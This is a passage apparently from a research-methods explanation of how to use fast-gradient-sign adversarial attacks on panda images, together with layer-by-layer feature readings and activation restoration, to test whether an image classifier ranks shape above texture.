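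The last step repeats the measurements on ordinary panda images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, first at the original strength of about 1/255 of the pixel range and then at higher strengths. For each successful attack, the researcher reads the shape and fur features layer by layer. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) distinguishes two ways an attack can make a network misclassify a stop sign. The attack can keep the network from detecting that the sign is red and octagonal, or it can leave both concepts in place and break their link to "stop sign". The paper proposes attacks aimed at the link but reports no experiments.

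If the shape features in the attacked panda image now indicate a gibbon, the network may still rank shape above texture, and the error comes from fragile shape features. If the shape features still indicate a panda and the fur features have switched to gibbon, the answer "gibbon" is evidence against the network ranking shape above texture, provided the fur features are no more active than in ordinary photographs. To confirm which features were responsible, the researcher can restore each group's original activity in the attacked run, one group at a time, and see which changes the answer back to "panda".

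If neither does, the attack may have worked through features outside both groups, or through a weakness specific to that network, which separately trained copies could help reveal. In either case, the gibbon label would be no evidence of how the network ranks shape and fur.
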